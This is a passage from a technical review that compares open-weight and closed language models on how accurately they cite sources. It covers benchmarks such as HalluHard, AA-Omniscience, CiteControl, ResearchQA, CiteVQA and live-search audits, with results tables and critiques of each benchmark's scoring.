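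The judge extracts only claims that have citations, so uncited statements do not affect the rate. This makes the rate closer to a measure of citation precision than of recall. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims for each model and subject.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks for packages and functions that do not exist. A response fails if it contains even one. The average in the last column below therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

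| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight, no search* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
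| *Closed, no search* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 54.7% | 75.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| *Closed, with search* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

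The open-weight models' average failure rates were at least 22 points higher than the best closed model's without search. Excluding programming, which has little to do with citations, their averages ranged from 77.5% to 86.2%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.2. They did about as well as the small closed models GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5. That may be why Naser, whose closed models were all small, found open-weight and closed models about equal, while Fan and colleagues did not. The gap was widest on legal cases. On research papers and medical guidelines, every model without search failed on about three-quarters or more of its claims.

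The open-weight models date from November and December 2025, so none of these results applies directly to Kimi K3.1 Pro or other recent releases. The judge's 87.9% agreement with people was measured on only ten responses about research papers, which together contained just over 120 claims.

Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2, whose average fell from 58.8% to 53.8%, but did not help DeepSeek. More reasoning did not consistently help either, as GPT-5.2 scored 28.8% on legal questions at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to make errors. Anyone running an open-weight model can set its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, but changing the temperature had almost no effect. GLM-4.7's average stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%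 at three settings.

#### Search and the two kinds of failure

Fan and colleagues tested the open-weight models without search because the services they used to access the models did not offer it. The 30.2% for Claude with search therefore cannot be fairly compared with the 75.8% for DeepSeek without it. A fair comparison would connect the open-weight models to a search tool as well.

For the closed models, separate failure rates on research papers show what search changed.

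| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate. It gives the share of claims that had a correct citation but were not supported by the cited work. A reader who checked only that the work existed would have accepted these claims.

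Search removed most of the reference failures for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that had a real reference but unsupported content, while GPT-5.2's share barely changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from a link. If so, GPT-5.2 was citing papers after seeing little more than a title and an extract, and Claude's better result may partly reflect easier sources.

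Results were sometimes worse with search. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming from 25.7% to 29.0%.

#### Errors in later turns

On the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later in conversations about research papers.

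| Model | Incorrect references in first answer | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |

These numbers seem too small to account for much of the rise. At least 79% of the incorrect references were never repeated, and for DeepSeek more than 93% were not. A model can build on an earlier error without repeating the citation, which this count would miss. Another plausible explanation is that follow-up questions ask for finer detail, which models remember less well. In programming, where Fan and colleagues say later questions narrow to a specific piece of code, the rates fell over the conversation.

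A smaller experiment supports the idea that obscure detail is the harder problem. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that do not exist and others about real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline the questions about nonexistent works and guess wrongly about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess.

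### Guessing and declining

Both of these audits told the models to cite, which discourages refusal. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does not penalize models for declining to answer. It also requires no citations, so it measures what models know from memory and how willing they are to guess. Models answer 6,000 short questions on 42 topics without tools, and each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

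The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct:

$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate $h$ is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. The share of all questions it answers wrongly is therefore $h(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the share it answers correctly.

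Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that accuracy rose from 33% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to 46% for Kimi K3, but that the hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. The remaining rows of the table follow from those figures.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 33% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Incorrect, share of all questions | 26% | 28% |
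| Partly correct or not attempted | 41% | 26% |
| Incorrect, share of correct and incorrect answers | 44% | 37% |

The share of questions answered wrongly hardly changed. The two models scored +6 and +18 on Artificial Analysis's index of percentage correct minus percentage incorrect, which implies that they answered 27% and 28% of questions wrongly. Kimi K3 answered many more questions, mostly correctly, so fewer questions were left unanswered or wrong, while the number of wrong answers stayed about the same.

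Whether this is a regression depends on what the user needs. A definite answer from Kimi K3 is more likely to be right than one from Kimi K2.6, but K3 is also more likely to give a wrong answer to a question beyond its knowledge, which K2.6 would more often have declined. This is a concern for cited answers because a model that guesses readily may also fill gaps in its sources from memory.

A very low hallucination rate can mean that a model rarely answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it does not get right. Judged only by that 57% hallucination rate, it would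 look worse than Kimi K3.

However, the December figures come from version 1.1 of the test, while the Kimi results come from the original. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

On that version, open-weight models improved quickly during 2026. In March, the most accurate open-weight model was Kimi K2.5 with 34.3%, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 with 33.5%, according to Artificial Analysis. GLM-5 scored 26.9% and gpt-oss-120b 21.5%, while the best closed model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 55.9%. Kimi K3 scored 46% in July, level with Claude Opus 4.6 in the March results. Hallucination rates have varied more. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) described Llama 3.1 405B's 51% as one of the lowest.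 By April 2026, Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a rate of 25%, then the third-lowest on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

A model that knows more facts can still be worse at recalling references. In the March results, Kimi K2.5 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 28.8% with reasoning and 23.1% without. Yet in Naser's audit, 47.2% of Kimi's references failed the strict match, compared with 28.9% of DeepSeek's, and Kimi's failure rate was still ten points higher at the looser threshold.

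## Tests on supplied and retrieved documents

A model that answers from documents in its prompt doesn't have to remember that a source exists, but it still has to find and cite every passage that supports its answer. Open-weight models do this well when one short passage contains the answer. They do much worse when the answer depends on several passages in a long text, although even then the best of them do about as well as some leading closed models. When the documents are page images, every open-weight model tested so far does much worse than the best closed models. None of these tests includes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

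### Quotations from a single paper

In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) collected 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers in eight fields. Some questions require a single fact, some an explanation of a theme or method, and some a conclusion that draws on distant sections. Others have a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none. The models answered through a chat program that retrieves passages from the paper and requires a quotation for each claim.

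A second program then repaired the split words and odd characters that PDF extraction produces and searched the paper's extracted text for each quotation. Imran and Solanky call the share of quotations found this way "citation accuracy". Matching a quotation does not show whether it supports the answer, but two other measures come closer. One is the share of quotations that match a passage listed in advance as evidence for the question. The other is the share of necessary sections from which the model quoted at least one listed passage.

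| Model | Weights | Quotations found in paper | Quotations matching listed evidence | Necessary sections covered | False-premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.845 | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.739 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.835 | 0.491 | 0.913 | 0.652 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.834 | 0.647 | 0.902 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.817 | 0.723 | 0.955 | 0.870 |
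| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.809 | 0.569 | 0.876 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.870 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.478 |

Each model answered the same 100 questions, too few for the half-point gap between GLM-4.7 and the best closed model to be meaningful. GLM-4.7 quoted about as accurately as any of the six closed models but covered fewer of the necessary sections than five of them. gpt-oss-120b was last or nearly last on every measure except the share of quotations that matched listed evidence.

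The comparison may slightly favor the open-weight models. The chat program sent the PDF to models that could read PDFs and the extracted text to the rest. GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b read only text, so they could copy quotations, including any extraction errors, from the same text the matcher searched. No model scored above 0.845, but some of the failures are probably faithful quotations that the matcher failed to match, rather than inventions.

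The false-premise score needs more caution. An answer gets 1 if the model refuses or if all of its quotations are in the paper, and 0 if any quotation is not. A model could therefore get full marks by accepting the false premise and quoting real text. It could also do badly just by inventing quotations at its usual rate, even if false premises gave it no special trouble. For example, if gpt-oss-120b gave two quotations per answer and each had a 70% chance of passing, it would score 49%, almost exactly what it got.

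The sample is also small. All eight scores are multiples of 1/23, so the 100 questions probably included 23 with false premises. If so, gpt-oss-120b passed 11, GLM-4.7 passed 18 and the two leaders passed 20 each. The 95% confidence intervals are about 29% to 67% for gpt-oss-120b, 58% to 90% for GLM-4.7 and 68% to 95% for the leaders. gpt-oss-120b is probably worse than the leaders, but a two-question difference is too small to rank GLM-4.7 below them.

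The eight models differed most on questions that combined sections of the paper, where the share of quotations found in the paper ranged from 0.444 to 0.821. On simple lookups, no model fell below 0.703. A Gemini model also rated each answer's factual accuracy from 1 to 5, but all eight models averaged between 4.7 and 5.0, so these ratings barely reflected the differences in citation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, wrote the questions, and no outside experts have validated a sample of them.

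### Right answers with missing evidence

A low citation score can mean that the answer was wrong, so no citation could have supported it. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish this from the case where the answer is right but the citations are incomplete. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is a *response failure*. If it gives the right date but cites only the second document, that is a *citation failure*, because a reader cannot verify the whole answer from that citation.

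Their benchmark, CiteControl, uses questions with known answers and known evidence, so the scores do not depend on a checker. Each question comes with about 20 documents. Let $E$ be the set of documents the answer needs and $C$ the first $|E|+1$ documents that the model cites. The score for a question is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|},$$

and Buchmann and Gurevych average it over only those questions that the model answered correctly. They tested 18 models, 16 of them open-weight. The last column below gives the share of the multi-document chain questions that each model answered correctly.

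| Model | One document, answer stated | One document, yes or no | Chain of 2–4 documents | Two news articles | Chains answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 94.5 | 96.1 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 50.4% |
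| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 68.6% |

With one relevant document, every model above 3 billion parameters was close to perfect. On chains, larger models did better within the Qwen3 family, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Comparisons between models are rough here because each model is scored only on the questions it answers, which could be just the easy chains.

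The averages also understate the problem. gpt-oss-120b answered roughly 1,540 of the 2,417 chain questions correctly, but in 825 of those answers it failed to cite at least one document that the answer needed, so more than half of its correct answers could not be fully verified from their citations. For GPT-5.2, the share was about 30%. In the 825 cases, 92% of the documents that gpt-oss-120b cited were right, but it cited 1.3 too few on average. A reader who checked these citations would seldom find an irrelevant one and might not notice that a step was missing.

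The missing document usually comes from early in the chain. Models tend to cite the document that contains the answer word for word and omit the ones that led to it, such as the one identifying Kinshasa. They don't seem to omit a document merely because it never states the answer, since they cited almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where no document contains the answer as such. Some of the news questions ask for the time between two events, so neither article states the answer and the model has to use both. Most models had higher recall on these than on questions where one article stated the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an exact match makes the model more likely to cite that article alone.

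#### Adding other ways to choose citations

Someone running an open-weight model can also choose citations without relying on the ones the model writes. A retriever can rank the documents by their similarity to the question and answer. Another method considers documents that receive a lot of *attention* while the model writes its answer. Attention weights determine how much each word draws on the words before it, and providers of closed models do not expose them. Buchmann and Gurevych fitted a weighted sum of the similarity scores, the attention scores and the probability the model gave to each of its own citations.

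In the table below, the benchmark columns show averages across the four CiteControl question sets. The last two columns come from questions on scientific articles and summaries of government reports. For these, a checker decided whether the two top-ranked passages supported each statement.

| Model | Benchmark, own citations | Benchmark, retriever alone | Benchmark, combined | Other texts, own citations | Other texts, combined |
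|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 7.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 52.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.9 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 44.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.8 | 85.9 | 92.8 | 53.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 55.9 | 60.5 |

The smallest model gained 60 points, nearly all of them from the retriever. Qwen3 32B, which already cited better than the retriever, gained 4.5 points from the combination. On the other texts, attention contributed more, and one attention method alone gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 81.2.

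A real system would probably gain less than the combined method did on the benchmark. The method always cited $|E|+1$ documents, which requires knowing how many the answer needs. The models were not given this number, and their main error was to stop citing too early. The method did not have this advantage on the other texts, where it always cited two passages.

### One score for the answer and its evidence

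CiteControl's documents are mostly short paragraphs. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran a similar test on much longer texts and gave credit only for complete evidence. They number every line of the text, and the model returns an answer with the numbers of the lines it used. If $L$ is the set of lines it cites and $G$ the set of lines that contain the annotated evidence, then

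$$\text{joint} = 1 \text{ if the answer is correct and } G \subseteq L; \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

In one example, line 56 reports that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and line 67 gives the company's base as Mumbai. The question is which wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. The answer "FitBand" scores 1 if it cites both lines and 0 if it cites only line 56. Citing extra lines does not lower the score.

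The most realistic of Banerjee and colleagues' four tests uses MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions on 609 news articles. Each question requires two to four facts from different articles. In the long-context condition, the model received every article that contained evidence plus 20 random others, about 241,000 characters in total. The team first tested three closed models on 50 questions and later three open-weight models on 200.

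| Model | Weights | Correct, answer only | Correct, with citations | All evidence cited | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 88.0% | 88.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Open | 75.5% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 82.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 80.0% | 78.0% | 40.0% | 28.0% |
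| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 68.0% | 82.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to the two weak open-weight models than to GLM-5.2 or GPT-5. gpt-oss-120b answered 54% of the questions correctly but cited all the evidence for only 2%.

The 2% figure may understate how often the model cited text that supported its answers. The annotations list one passage for each fact, and news articles repeat themselves and each other, so a model could cite a supporting line and still get no credit. ResearchQA, by contrast, accepts any of several listed passages. The length and format of the text probably matter as well. On CiteControl's chain questions, the same model answered correctly and cited every necessary document about 30% of the time, by the counts above, when given 20 numbered paragraphs and three worked examples. Here it had to pick out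 a few lines from a text the length of a short novel.

#### What citing does to the answer

Requiring citations raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 21 and Nemotron's by 27. With the latter two, users have to choose between more accurate answers and answers they can at least try to check. Among the closed models, Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points (seven questions out of 50), GPT-5 gained four points and Gemini lost two.

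Part of the loss may come from the prompt, which required the model to return only an answer and line numbers. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues planted facts in text assembled from books, at lengths from 10,000 to a million characters. On questions that needed two steps of inference, letting the model write up to three sentences of reasoning before its answer and citations raised accuracy by 23.6 points for both gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2. It also helped every other model they tried. They did not repeat the experiment on the news questions, so it is unknown whether reasoning first would recover the 21 points.

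The planted facts also show which of two necessary facts a model leaves out. One fact might be that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the other, in a different sentence, that brandade is a dish of salted cod. A model asked which character cannot eat brandade should cite both sentences.

| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the food |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
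| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 often did not cite the fact about the food, perhaps because they already knew what brandade is. The weaker open-weight models usually cited neither fact.

### Why search finds some of the evidence but rarely all of it

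In the retrieval condition, a search program selected the text given to the model. Banerjee and colleagues split all 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks of up to 256 tokens and ranked the chunks by how similar their embeddings were to the question's. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

Simple probability explains much of the gap. On the 50 questions that the closed models answered, the top ten chunks contained about half of all the necessary facts. Suppose that the search finds each of a question's $n$ facts with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then

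$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^n, \qquad P(\text{all}) = q^n.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and three facts, the search finds at least one of them 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. Each additional fact raises the chance of finding at least one and lowers the chance of finding them all.

Similarity ranking can also place a necessary passage far down the list if it has little in common with the question. For example, "Which character cannot eat brandade?" shares no distinctive word with a sentence about Stuart being vegan. The program can easily find the definition of brandade, a cod dish, but the link between cod and veganism is apparent only after reading both sentences. In the million-character texts, the program had to return 890 of about 5,730 chunks to include both facts for every two-step question, compared with 96 chunks for questions that needed one fact. These are worst-case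 figures because they are set by the hardest question.

Models answered fewer news questions correctly from retrieved chunks than from whole articles.

| Model (with citations) | Correct, articles supplied | Correct, top 10 chunks | Correct, top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 52.5% | 74.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 41.5% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 48.2% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

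Banerjee and colleagues make clear that this comparison of long prompts with retrieval is not a fair one. In the long-context condition, the necessary articles were always among 20 random ones, whereas in the retrieval condition the program had to find them among 609. The irrelevant text in the retrieval condition was probably also harder to handle, since the program had selected it for its resemblance to the question. The gap therefore combines the loss from an open search with any effect of the splitting, and the two can't be separated.

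#### What a chunk loses

In a second test, the supplied and retrieved text came from the same pool of documents. Each question was about a natural language processing paper, identified by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. The model either read that paper along with ten others or received the three paragraphs ranked highest in a search of those eleven papers.

Splitting a paper into paragraphs removes the information that these questions depend on. If a user asks which evaluation metrics Smith and colleagues used, the paragraph that lists the metrics is unlikely to mention Smith. All eleven papers have a paragraph about metrics, and without the title pages, the search program cannot identify Smith's. Each paragraph also loses the definitions and earlier statements that a reader would use to interpret it.

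GPT-5 graded the answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. On the 150 questions that the target paper could answer, GLM-5.2 averaged 0.735 with all eleven papers and 0.477 with three retrieved paragraphs. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.701 with all the papers and at best 0.537 with retrieval, and Nemotron averaged 0.523 and at best 0.450. The paragraphs came from the same eleven papers, but three is a small number, so retrieving more might have narrowed the gap.

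With retrieved paragraphs, the three models refused 21% to 33% of the answerable questions, compared with 7% to 12% when they had the full papers. Those refusals were reasonable, since the paragraphs often did not contain the answer. Refusing more often also raised GLM-5.2's score from 0.50 to 0.68 on the 50 questions that could not be answered from the paper. Averaging both kinds of question would therefore make the difference between full papers and retrieved paragraphs look much smaller, because a model gets credit for refusing an unanswerable question even if it refused only because the search failed.

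### Evidence as a region of a page

Many documents are PDFs whose evidence is in a table or figure. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that sees page images can locate the evidence for its answers. It has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages each. The model has to answer each question and give the page number and corner coordinates of a rectangle around each paragraph, table or figure it relied on.

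To compare a model's rectangle with the correct one, Ma and colleagues divide the area where they overlap by the total area they cover together. A ratio of at least 0.5 counts as a match, and recall $R$ is the share of crucial regions that the model matched. A judge model also rates the answer, $A$, and the relevance of the cited regions, $V$, from 0 to 5. The main score, *strict attributed accuracy*, is

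$$\text{SAA} = 1 \text{ if } A \ge 4 \text{ and } (V \ge 4 \text{ or } R \ge 0.6); \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Unlike the joint score for the news questions, the relevance rating can give credit for a region that supports the answer but is not on the list.

| Model | Weights | Page images | Answer score | Correct pages cited | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Original file | 86.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
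| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Full size | 87.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | Closed | Reduced | 81.3 | 64.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed | Full size | 85.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | Reduced | 72.3 | 57.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | Reduced | 69.8 | 49.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Reduced | 74.3 | 44.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | Reduced | 61.2 | 31.1 | 7.5 |

The open-weight models' answers scored 10 to 25 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but their SAA was more than 50 points lower. In the models that Ma and colleagues analyzed, a wrong page or wrong element accounted for 35% to 52% of failures. Rectangles around the right element but with the wrong edges accounted for only 1% to 5%, so imprecise drawing does not explain the gap. Qwen3-VL-235B cited only 58% of the pages that held crucial evidence.

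Strong models make the same error, but less often. Asked for the hourly rates in the optional years of a contract, GPT-5.4 listed them all correctly, starting at $170 for a technical lead. But the rectangle marking its citation enclosed a different price table, where the technical lead's rate was $145. A reader who checked that citation would think the correct answer was wrong.

Low image resolution may explain some of the gap, but it does not seem to be the main cause. The open-weight models received pages shrunk to at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because their context windows could not hold full-size ones. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels again, Qwen3-VL-235B's SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, so larger images might improve its citations. But the table shows that Seed2.0-Pro had an SAA of 44.1 with the same reduced images,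 nearly twice the best open-weight result, and Qwen3.6-Plus had only 17.5 with full-size images.

A weaker point is that Qwen3-VL-235B judged all the answers, including its own. Human experts gave 200 samples similar average scores, but those samples came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and similar averages can hide many disagreements on individual answers. Gemini 3 Flash also helped select the evidence, which may have favored the Gemini models. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 50-point difference.

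### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves to the model

Retrieval largely solves the problem of sources that do not exist. In HalluHard, web search removed most of the closed models' reference failures on research papers. Incomplete evidence is harder to fix, but better engineering helps. For the questions on language processing papers, Banerjee and colleagues put the paper's title at the start of every paragraph before computing the paragraph's embedding, then searched about 281 papers and retrieved ten paragraphs. The share of questions with complete evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Those figures probably count the 50 unanswerable questions, which need no evidence, as complete. Without them, the share would have risen from about 25% to 48%.

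The prompts were the same kind as before, so any improvement in the answers came from the search. On answerable questions, gpt-oss-120b's average grade rose from 0.497 to 0.623, GLM-5.2's from 0.497 to 0.597 and Nemotron's from 0.433 to 0.467. All three still scored 0.06 to 0.14 higher with the full text of eleven papers.

Another repair is a *reranker*, a model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the search results. In one text of a million characters, the embedding search needed 920 chunks to cover both facts for every two-step question. Reordering the results with the open-weight Qwen3-Reranker-8B reduced this to 149 chunks, and the text from 217,000 characters to 21,000. An older method that matches words needed 1,061 chunks.

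Giving models less to search also helps with page images. When Ma and colleagues gave four open-weight models only the pages that contained the evidence, their answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. When a question came with several documents, removing all but the relevant one raised the scores by 5 to 13 points.

All of these repairs give the model more of the relevant text, which improves its answers much more than its citations. On the news questions, increasing the number of chunks from 10 to 200 raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 21.5 points but its joint score by only 2.5, from 18.0% to 20.5%. The same change raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 10.5 points but lowered its joint score from 9% to 2%.

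The joint scores with few chunks are also too high. With four chunks, GPT-5 had a joint score of 34%, although the search found all the evidence for only 14% of those questions. A fact that the search missed has no line number in the prompt, so the scoring apparently did not require the model to cite it. This matters little with 200 chunks, because the search found all the evidence for 90% of the 50 questions checked.

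The claim that "the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading" therefore fits the answers, at least for GLM-5.2, but fits the citations poorly. When GLM-5.2 had every necessary article in its prompt, it answered 88.5% of the questions correctly but cited all the annotated evidence for only 35%. Better retrieval before the answer can't close that gap, because no necessary article was missing. A search after the answer might close part of it, as it did for Buchmann and Gurevych, by adding citations to documents that the model used or should have used but did not cite.

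## Live-search audits and the trade-off between relevance and support

The tests on supplied documents fix in advance what a model can cite. A model with live search picks its own sources from the web or a database, so an auditor has to fetch and read each one. Two such audits from 2026 include open-weight models. In both, most citations led to a source that exists, but far fewer led to one that fully supports the claim. Experiments that vary how a system cites give only weak evidence that live-search systems gain relevance at the expense of support.

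### Fourteen models as research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and asked each to write research reports with links to its sources. A program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to the unlinked sentences before it.

Each pair then received three yes-or-no scores. The first was whether the page loaded. For the second, a judge model read the first 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether it covered the same topic as the sentence. For the third, a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page, and failed the pair if the page contradicted them, omitted them or left them uncertain. Onweller and colleagues call this last score factual accuracy, but it measures support, because the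 judge checks only the cited page.

The table gives all three open-weight models and five of the eleven closed ones.

| Model | Weights | Questions with a cited report | Working links | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| Pixtral Large | Open | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
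| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Closed | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The open-weight models had the three lowest relevance scores of the fourteen models, and on most questions they produced no properly cited report. They also searched less, making 7 to 60 tool calls compared with 73 to 211 for the closed models. Open and closed models overlapped more on support, where Pixtral's 51.4% was higher than the scores of four closed models, including GPT-5.4.

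That result rests on very little data. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but Pixtral's success rate of 16.7% isn't possible with 130 questions, since 21 successes would give 16.2% and 22 would give 16.9%. All fourteen success rates are multiples of 1/30, so each model probably answered 30 questions. That would mean 12 reports from gpt-oss-120b, 9 from Llama and 5 from Pixtral.

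Pixtral's other percentages are consistent with only 37 citations, of which 24 were relevant and 19 supported. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its support score would run from about 36% to 67%. The real uncertainty is greater because citations in the same report tend to be supported or unsupported together. The scores also exclude every question for which a model produced no report with citations, and those questions may have been harder.

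Broken links explain part of the other two models' low scores. Llama's percentages are consistent with 99 citations, of which 80 loaded, 60 were relevant and 34 supported the sentence that cited them. Among the pages that loaded, 75% were relevant and 43% supported the sentence. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 82% and 29%, so even the relevant pages it cited usually did not support the sentence.

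The scoring may be too harsh on all the models. It checks a sentence against each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. ALCE avoids this by checking the sentence against all its cited passages together. The rule for unlinked sentences also requires one link to support a whole passage, including any comments the model adds itself. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's support decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

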